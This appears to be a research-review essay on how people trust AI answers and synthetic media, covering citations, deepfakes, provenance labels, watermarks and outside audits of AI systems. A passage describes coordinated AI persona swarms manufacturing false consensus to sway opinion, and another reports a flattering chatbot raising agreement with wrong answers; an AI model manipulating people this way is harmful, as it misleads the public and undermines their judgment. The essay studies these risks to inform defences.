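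*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans when AI seemed more capable and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans. For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer, even though it does at least as well as humans, because they want someone to treat them as individuals.

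Both preferences are modest. People favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations when the two conditions held, and favored humans by 0.50 otherwise. If one person rated the AI and another rated the human, and ratings followed a bell curve, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time in the first case, and the human would about 64% of the time in the second. Coders judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how personal the task was, so the result is a pattern across studies and does not prove that either condition causes the preference.

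Some evidence suggests that accuracy can outweigh people's preference for a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that had concluded that patients always prefer a human. They found that this was true only when the human and the AI had equally good records. Patients who knew that the AI had performed better clearly preferred it.

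Preferences may also be changing. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a slight average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

People would probably prefer AI for looking up facts, since the task is rarely personal and chatbots seem to cover a wide range of topics. Preferring AI is not overreliance if the AI is better, so researchers have to look at how people treat individual answers to find overreliance.

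### Links that support nothing

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults search results on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. All the text came from Google's AI Overviews. They told some participants that AI had written it and presented the same text to others as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it. This is the study's least secure result, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when the researchers reanalysed the data with a different method.

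Adding links to the AI answers increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Valid links and broken or made-up links increased trust equally. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it reached statistical significance for only three of the nine searches.

Other cues had a similar effect. Li and Aral displayed a randomly chosen figure for how many users had found an answer helpful, and people trusted answers with higher figures more. Participants who trusted AI answers more also spent less time on them, which suggests that they read them less critically.

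In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each on any topic. Participants got answers with no citations, one or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones that had appeared with other people's questions.

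Ding and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their finding that even random citations increased trust. Valid citations raised ratings by about 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore raised ratings by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Li and Aral's much larger experiment is better evidence that useless links make people more trusting.

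Participants in the smaller experiment could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only about 10% of the answers that had citations. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but this doesn't prove that checking made them more sceptical, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Discovering a random citation did not reduce their trust in the chatbot's next few answers. This differs from the finding in *Algorithm Aversion*, perhaps because an irrelevant link is a less obvious failure than a wrong forecast.

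The two experiments show that people treat links as a sign of quality without opening them. This habit is risky because, as Oumi found, most of Google's correct AI summaries had links that did not fully support them. Neither experiment tested whether people believed false answers.

### Faster decisions and missed errors

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a correct answer. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model current in early 2023.

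People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine. On the first four pairs they were about as accurate, choosing correctly 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the search engine group. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the back seats up, when the question was about the space with them folded down. On that pair, 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

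Of the 51 people with the AI tool, the 24 who got correct information from it all chose the right car, and the 27 who got wrong information all chose the wrong one. The 47% is therefore the share who got correct information, not the share who noticed the mistake. Most of the people who were misled had pasted the whole question into the tool, while those who asked several narrower questions got correct figures. Afterwards, the two groups rated their search results as equally reliable.

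The tool gave no links, so participants had fewer ways to check its answers than users of a current chatbot have. Newer models also make fewer mistakes of this kind. However, the experiment tested how people respond to a mistake, and better models do not necessarily make people more careful.

#### Highlighting doubtful claims

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to help people notice errors. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it writes. The researchers highlighted measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and for some participants they also highlighted the other measurements in green. On the difficult pair, 26% of people who saw no highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

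Highlighting helped because it made people check the answers that needed checking. Among participants who saw it and began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult pair, compared with 5 of 24 on an easier pair, where the tool's first answer was usually correct.

More than four in ten people chose the wrong car even though the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had arranged for the tool's errors to appear in red and for follow-up questions to get accurate answers. Highlighting would be less useful if a model were confident about its mistakes, and a green mark on a false claim might make things worse.

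Li and Aral also found that highlighting lowered trust in AI answers, even when some of the text was green. In the car experiment, however, highlighting doubled accuracy without significantly changing how reliable people thought the tool was. A company that measured only trust might remove a feature that was helping its users.

### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

The way a chatbot talks can also affect whether people believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

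*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study that compared four versions of an AI assistant. One had an icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a button for checking the answer, one required people to press that button before continuing, and one had none of these. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half pressed it when it was optional.

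People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the version that required everyone to press it is a fairer test of whether checking itself reduces trust. Because the assistant was always wrong, any increase in scepticism counted as an improvement. To find out whether the button helps people judge answers, researchers would need to include some true answers and see whether people still believed them.

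In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether people checked depended mostly on their own habits. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. They checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to question the chatbot that had given them the answer.

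Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree, such as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A web search would probably help more with a question that most reliable sites answer correctly.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. Their better results may therefore reflect the kind of people they were rather than their use of the tools, so it is risky to recommend checking one chatbot with another.

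In a study by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants used a chatbot that added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with this friendly version as with the neutral one. The researchers emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the increase for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. A friendly manner may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

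### Shopping with AI summaries

A summary can influence a decision without stating anything false. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

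That is a big difference, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. A summary leaves out most of a review's detail, which might make people more willing to buy no matter who wrote it. Comparing AI summaries with human ones of the same length would help separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of summarizing. Participants also spent no money and only said what they would do.

Live Science reports that the AI changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, but an earlier version of the research suggests that these changes don't explain the result. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that when models changed the sentiment of an electronics review, they most often turned a positive review into a neutral one, which should have made people less likely to buy.

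The article's headline also mentions a "60% hallucination rate", which readers could take to mean that most of the summaries were false. The closest figure in the earlier version is 57%, from a separate test in which small models judged whether news stories were true. The stories were about events that happened after the models were trained. The shopping experiment is a reason to study AI summaries more closely, but it is weak evidence that people trust them too much.

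### Would more scepticism help?

People can make two kinds of mistake with an AI answer: they can believe a false one or reject a true one. How often each happens depends on the accuracy of the system as well as on its users:

false answers believed = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

true answers rejected = share of answers that are right × share of right answers rejected

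Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. She believes a wrong answer in 8% of cases (0.10 × 0.80) and rejects a right one in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). Overall, she accepts 93.5% of the answers, which is close to the chatbot's 90% accuracy, so she looks well calibrated even though she believes most of the wrong answers.

Now suppose she reads articles about AI mistakes and becomes more suspicious of every answer, so both acceptance rates fall by 30 percentage points. The table compares this with what happens if she learns to spot more of the wrong answers but still accepts as many right ones as before.

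| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Believes a falsehood | Rejects a truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 80% | 8% of cases | 4.5% of cases |
| More suspicious of everything | 65% | 50% | 5% of cases | 31.5% of cases |
| Better at spotting errors | 95% | 50% | 5% of cases | 4.5% of cases |

By being generally suspicious, she avoids three false beliefs in every 100 answers but rejects 27 more true ones. That is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a truth. It might if she is asking about the dose of a medicine, but probably not if she wants to know when a museum opens. The harm of rejecting a true answer also depends on what she does next. She loses only a few minutes if she looks it up somewhere reliable, but if she goes on believing something false, she would have been better off trusting the chatbot.

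If the chatbot were less accurate and half of its answers were wrong, the same loss of trust would prevent 15 false beliefs per 100 answers but also lead people to reject 15 true answers. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half of the time, and their results fit this pattern. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, the more trusting participants would probably have done better overall.

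Telling right answers from wrong ones therefore matters more than how much people trust AI overall, but people are not very good at it. When Yazan and colleagues' participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. This suspicion made them slightly less accurate overall. Participants who felt familiar with a subject were also more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it.

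Knowing more about chatbots seemed more useful. Participants who said they knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong and not measurably worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. Their gain across all questions was small enough to be due to chance, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. A stronger test would be to teach a random half of participants about AI errors, then measure how many right and wrong answers each half accepted.

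Using AI to judge information could also make people worse at judging it themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they decided whether news headlines and images were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21% on average. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items without AI had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, but if larger ones confirm the decline, people who regularly ask AI what is true may find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

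## Does synthetic media make people doubt genuine evidence, and do labels help?

Synthetic media can make people doubt genuine evidence. Many people mistake real photographs for AI-made ones, and readers who learn how hard it is to tell the difference trust news slightly less. Politicians can also gain support by calling a true story fake, although in experiments this mostly failed when the story included video. Labels have helped only a little, because most AI-made material carries none and people often overlook or misread the labels that do appear.

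### Believing a fake and disbelieving something real

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. In a deepfake, a real person seems to say or do something they never said or did. Viewers may believe it, or become so wary of deepfakes that they dismiss genuine recordings.

In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to tell AI-made material from genuine material. People were right 55.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 62% on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text, but the margins of error were so wide that none of these scores was clearly better than guessing. AI tools have improved since, so people without help probably do no better now.

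These scores don't show how often fakes fool people in daily life. Participants were told to look for fakes and saw many of them, whereas most news photographs are genuine. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 photographs, 20 of them fake, and judges both kinds correctly 55% of the time. She would believe 9 fakes and reject 441 genuine photographs, although few people examine every picture that suspiciously.

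There is some evidence that people doubt genuine photographs outside detection tests. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-made image. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling where the picture had come from, and many who had seen the real photograph thought it was AI-made.

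### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. For example, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

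In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the tactic works. They used four real scandals involving US politicians. All five studies described the scandals in text, and two also showed some participants video. The researchers then added a made-up response from the politician.

In some responses, the politician cast doubt on what anyone could know. Spain's foreign minister did this in 2017 when he responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos and that people should be patient. In other responses, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally, as Fouts did when he accused his critics of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

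Both tactics increased support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and they worked across party lines. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the false claim also worked better than apologising or saying nothing. However, Schiff and colleagues conclude only that it was at least as effective as a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come simply from denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes.

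The effect largely disappeared when people had watched the scandal on video. Casting doubt did not help the politician, although blaming opponents did in one of the two video studies. The researchers also expected the false claims to reduce trust in the media, but generally found no such effect. The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal either. Some people apparently still believed the story but were more willing to forgive the politician, perhaps because the denial gave supporters an excuse to stay loyal.

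This is good evidence that politicians can benefit from dismissing genuine material as fake, but weaker evidence that deepfakes are the reason. If they were, the tactic should have worked best against video, and it didn't. However, the experiments are several years old, and viewers in 2026 have much better grounds for suspecting a video than viewers had then. Repeating the video studies now would show whether video is still as hard to dismiss. In another experiment, the researchers found that a fact-check could wipe out the politician's gain, so the gain also depends on whether voters see a rebuttal.

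### What happened to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers

If people can't tell what is real, they might give up on news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a large centre-left German newspaper. During a survey, SZ showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-made ones. The researchers then tracked how often people visited SZ's website and whether they kept their subscriptions.

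The exercise raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1, including their trust in SZ. Yet daily visits to SZ rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and five months later subscriber retention was 1.1% higher. Because few subscribers were leaving anyway, the researchers equate this to about a one-third drop in cancellations, which implies that roughly 22 in every 1,000 subscribers left instead of 33.

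beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes Campante's explanation that trustworthiness becomes more valuable when it is scarce. Suppose a reader believes 90% of what she sees in SZ and 60% of what she sees on social media, and after the exercise she believes 87% and 45%. She trusts both less, but SZ's lead has grown from 30 points to 42, so she has more reason to turn to it for news.

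Readers reported less trust in SZ but relied on it more, so a survey that measured only trust would have made the exercise look harmful to the newspaper.

The result is encouraging for publishers with an established reputation. A new or obscure outlet has no existing advantage in trust to increase, and might lose trust instead. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at SZ, and the exercise came from the newspaper, so some readers may have stayed because they appreciated the warning, not because they wanted to avoid fakes. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, a registered trial, could help answer part of this question. It splits about 150,000 subscribers of a large German news outlet into three groups and gives one group an article and quiz about spotting AI-made videos. If people who learn to spot fakes also read more, feeling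 helpless about fakes is not what sends readers to a trusted outlet.

### AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used synthetic media on a much larger scale in the US midterm elections of November 2026, though there was no control group for measuring its effects. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck (2026) credits these figures to the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

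The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, published counts during the campaign. The first two rows of the table come from its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the last row comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| Count published or ending | Adverts found | Spending | Adverts that did not disclose AI |
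|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% |

The spending totals cover the full cost of showing each advert, even if AI made only a small part of it, such as a handshake shot that would once have come from a stock library. The totals are small by the standards of American campaigns. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the two sides spent $463 million on advertising in Senate races in the two weeks to October 11 alone, more than three times the total the project had found for adverts made with AI in the whole campaign.

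The project warns that it missed some adverts, because it is often impossible to tell whether AI was involved. It found adverts partly by searching for disclaimers, which made those with one easier to find, so the true share without a disclaimer was probably higher than 70%. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that disclosure was lacking despite state laws on the subject.

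James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was among the candidates most often deepfaked. An advert from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Another, from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, made him appear to read out social media posts he had actually written years earlier. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the words "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner in a font easy to miss.

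Talarico had written the posts, but he had never read them out approvingly on camera, and his apparent pleasure in them was part of the message. A viewer who noticed the label would know the footage was fake but might still get a false idea of how he felt about the posts.

Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The election results can't establish that the ads didn't sway voters, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. They might have cost him some votes, or won him some from people who disliked them. The size of the audience is also hard to establish. PolitiFact found that one group's AI adverts had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June, but that figure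 includes repeat views by the same person.

Campaigns are likely to try more precise targeting next. In a shorter radio version, *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reports that AI companies' data from these elections will help aim future adverts at very specific audiences. But personalisation added less than half a point to a message's persuasive effect in the British chatbot experiments, which is a reason to doubt that targeting alone would make such adverts much more effective.

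Rogelberg reports that Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, worries that voters will see so many fakes that they decide to believe nothing. We cannot tell from counting adverts whether this is happening, but researchers could test it by showing people a genuine but embarrassing video of a candidate, then comparing how many believe it in places that had many deepfake adverts and in similar places that had few.

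### Coordinated AI personas

A fake crowd can be harder to recognise than a fake video. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that one operator could soon run large groups of AI personas that coordinate with each other with little human direction. Older bots mostly copied and pasted the same message, but each of these personas could have its own history and writing style, join a community, and adapt its messages to the replies it gets.

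Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger of the personas as synthetic consensus, the false impression that most people agree. Someone who sees forty apparently unconnected neighbours oppose a new shelter may change her mind or keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, even if none of their arguments persuade her. Each comment could be a reasonable opinion with no false claims, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

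Sceptics reply that producing more material does not create more demand for it. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because false stories were already plentiful and only a small group of people wanted them. Schiff and colleagues summarise similar research, in which fake news makes up a small part of most people's reading. The Pravda network also fits this view, since it published millions of articles but attracted few human readers.

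This reply is stronger against fake articles than against fake crowds, because people don't have to seek out a swarm that has joined a group they already read. Personas could also like and reply to each other's posts so that ranking algorithms show them to more people. Attention is limited, but a swarm might draw some of it away from real users.

Even so, a swarm needs accounts that last long enough for people to believe them, and coordination leaves traces. Schroeder and colleagues propose, among other defences, looking for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. But genuine campaigns also produce sudden agreement, because supporters share slogans and post on the same day, so careless detection would silence them. Politicians could also benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing real protesters as bots, just as they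 can dismiss real recordings as fake.

The article is a forecast by 22 researchers, several of whom have run experiments on misinformation. It gives good reasons to expect such swarms, but it doesn't measure how many exist or whether they have changed anyone's opinion.

### How provenance marks work and fail

A provenance mark is a label, watermark or signed record of how a piece of content was made. People can read labels themselves, but software has to detect watermarks and signed records.

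A signed record works like a tamper-evident seal. When a camera that supports signing takes a picture, it records details such as the time and the device, along with a digital fingerprint of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record, and recalculate the fingerprint to check that the image hasn't changed. Editing software can add further signed entries, including one for the use of AI. The best-known standard is C2PA, which companies often present to users as "Content Credentials".

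The record is attached to the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove it when people upload pictures. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture shows a real scene, because someone can use a trusted camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image or recording, it is a pattern of changes too slight for people to notice. A method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses a secret rule to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves each time the model writes a word, and nudges the model towards green. A detector that knows the rule counts the green words and calculates how surprising the total is:

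z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (half the square root of all words)

In a 200-word passage written by a person, about 100 words would be green by chance. If 140 are green, z is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. But if someone rewrites half of the passage, the count might drop to 120 and z to 2.8. A detector that flagged every passage with a z of 2.8 or higher would wrongly flag about one human passage in 400.

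Watermarks survive a screenshot better than signed records do, but people can weaken them by cropping, compressing or paraphrasing. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person made something. A watermark can also make genuine evidence look fake. For example, a politician's aide could run a genuine photograph of a scandal through an AI editor that adds a watermark, circulate the new copy, and point to it as proof that the scandal was fake.

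Signed records on genuine material seem more useful against the liar's dividend than marks on AI-made material. A newspaper with a signed original can answer a politician who calls its photograph fake. But a bystander's phone video usually has no such record, and if people come to expect one, the politician gains a new excuse to dismiss the video.

### What labels do to belief

Even a correct label can mislead people. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK and labelled some of them "AI-generated". The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole story without supervision, so they would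 be too sceptical of a headline if the publisher had used AI only to suggest it.

Labels in use have caused the same confusion. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched. The company then changed the wording to "AI info", which is less misleading but also less informative.

Labelling some fakes may make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines, people believed the false headlines without warnings more than they did when there were no warnings at all. They called this the implied truth effect. The warnings were about accuracy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI labels, but if some fakes have an AI label, people can likewise take its absence as a sign that a video is real.

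How much the absence of a label should reassure anyone depends on how many fakes have one:

chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made = unlabelled AI videos ÷ all unlabelled videos

Suppose 20 out of 100 videos are AI-made. If 30% of those are labelled, roughly the rate among the midterm adverts, 14 of the 94 unlabelled videos are AI-made. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a video is AI-made only from 20% to 15%, which should hardly change a viewer's mind. If 95% are labelled, only one of the 81 unlabelled videos is AI-made. Viewers would then be right to worry less about unlabelled videos, but the one fake among them would be unusually convincing. The worst case is a viewer who assumes that nearly all AI-made videos are labelled when few are.

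Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the implied truth effect, and even slightly reversed it, because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. This is another argument for marking genuine material as well as fakes.

Adena and colleagues tested whether disclosure drives readers away from a publisher. They labeled some AI images and credited some real photographs, then measured whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. On average, demand hardly changed between the versions. But people who thought the picture was AI-made, even when it was a real photograph, were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and their perceptions of the outlet's quality were lower by a similar amount.

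These two results are compatible if few people noticed or remembered the labels. For instance, if a label made 10 more people in every 100 realise that an image was AI-made, and each of them became 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, overall demand would fall by only one point. A more prominent label might inform more people and reduce demand further. The 10-point figure may overstate the effect of believing an image is AI-made, because the researchers assigned pictures and labels at random but could not assign beliefs. People who already thought poorly of the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photographs.

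The larger risk for a publisher that uses real photographs is that readers will think they are fake. A credit might help, but only if readers see it.

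## How can outsiders check a system they cannot see inside?

Anyone with the right public key can check a signed photograph, but an AI answer or a social media feed carries no such record of what shaped it. Outsiders can still question a system, open accounts on it and run experiments. They can learn a lot this way about what the system shows people, and sometimes about how it affects them. They can rarely learn why it behaves as it does, or how often ordinary users encounter a fault found in a test.

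### What companies keep secret, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, and social media companies rarely publish the current weights in their ranking algorithms. Google says it shows an AI summary when the summary adds something to the ordinary results and it is highly confident in the answer. But Xu and colleagues note that Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of subjects for which it withholds summaries.

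Companies give three main reasons for secrecy: rivals could copy a ranking formula or a system prompt, spammers could exploit it, and records of what people read and ask are private. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a procedure in EU law for giving researchers data while protecting companies' security and trade secrets as well as users' privacy.

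Platforms also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. The same platforms regularly sell such data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. That makes their privacy argument less convincing, although researchers may want more detailed records than customers buy.

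Social media companies give researchers less access to data than they used to. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

### Ways to test a system

The cheapest way to audit AI systems is to ask several of them the same set of questions and grade the answers. This shows which system does best on those questions and what kinds of mistakes each one makes, but not what caused the mistakes or how often people get wrong answers to their own questions. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks testing Google's AI summaries through the ordinary search page is a good method. He says it is also the only one, because such products don't usually give researchers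 more controlled access.

Researchers can also use automated accounts, sometimes called sockpuppets. If a system repeatedly shows different posts to two accounts that differ only in the politics they display, it is probably responding to their politics. Xu and colleagues removed personal history by running each search in a fresh browser, from servers in Northern Virginia. Their results show what Google returns there to someone with no search history, which may differ from what it returns to someone who has been signed in for years. Tests with automated accounts also can't measure whether the content changes people's opinions.

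Browser extensions record what real people see. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues paid participants extra to run one, but only 599 of the 4,965 people who finished the study (about one in eight) ran it at the end of the study. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. An extension can therefore accurately record some people's feeds without those feeds being representative of all users'.

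To find out whether a system changes people's opinions, researchers need to randomly assign people to different versions of it. Gauthier and colleagues could do this without X's help because X offered two feeds. Google gives users no way to turn off AI summaries, so researchers have to alter the page, for instance with a browser extension that hides the summary. A randomised experiment establishes the average effect on participants over the weeks it ran, but not why the algorithm picked the posts it did or whether anyone at the company wanted that result.

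Researchers with privileged access can answer some of those questions, because only the company has the score it gave each post, the searches people actually made and the results of its own experiments on users. But they then depend on the company to hand over complete records and to leave the system unchanged while they study it. Meta helped academics study Facebook in 2020, but during the project it also introduced emergency measures that changed the ordinary feed.

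### Why AI answers are particularly hard to audit

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, in different languages and for different users. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, even a model with a particular name can change between tests. An audit should at least report the date, the language, the type of account and how many times the researchers asked each question.

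Many researchers use the developer interface, which lets their software send thousands of questions automatically, instead of the public chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two give the same results. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes, five times each.

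The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than in the public chatbot. Two attempts at the same question agreed 96.9% of the time through the developer interface and 94.8% of the time in the chatbot. The order of the systems often changed too, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings. On one test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the developer interface but scored slightly lower than Haiku in the chatbot.

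Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. They also switched off web search where they could, so the gap could be larger or smaller for questions about the news. Still, the gap supports OpenAI's objection to Convovo's test of voting recommendations and shows why that test was worth repeating in the apps.

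Companies can also fix a system's responses to the questions in a test without fixing the underlying fault. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Someone who repeated NPR's searches would now find an improvement, but that wouldn't show how Bing handles the next false story. Auditors could guard against this by giving the company a randomly chosen half of the failed questions and keeping the other half secret. If responses improved only for the half the company received, it would have fixed little beyond those questions.

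The most common objection to outside audits is that their questions aren't typical. Google made this objection to both NPR and Oumi, and it is often correct, because auditors deliberately choose questions that might expose a problem. But only Google has the record of what people really ask. Sap worries most about wrong answers to health questions, and says the danger is hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. A company that wanted to settle the dispute could remove personal details from a random sample of real searches and let independent researchers grade the answers.

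### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an auditor thinks a chatbot gets about 10% of its answers wrong and wants a more exact figure. The usual margin of error, which should include the true rate in 95 out of 100 such tests, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of independent answers)

For a margin of one percentage point, she needs 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01², or about 3,460 answers. A margin of five points takes only about 140. Measuring improvement takes more answers, because both tests have a margin of error. If the error rate fell from 10% to 9%, she would need about 6,600 answers in each test to measure the change to within one point.

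She might try to save work by asking 692 questions five times each, which also makes 3,460 answers. But a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again, so the repeats add less information than new questions would. The number of independent answers they are worth is:

independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per group − 1) × correlation)

Here a group is the five answers to one question. The correlation is 0 if a mistake in one answer makes mistakes in the others no more or less likely, and 1 if all five are always right or wrong together. The public chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with themselves about 95% of the time, which would imply a correlation of about 0.7 at a 10% error rate. Her 3,460 answers would then be as precise as about 900 independent ones, and the margin of error would be two percentage points instead of one.

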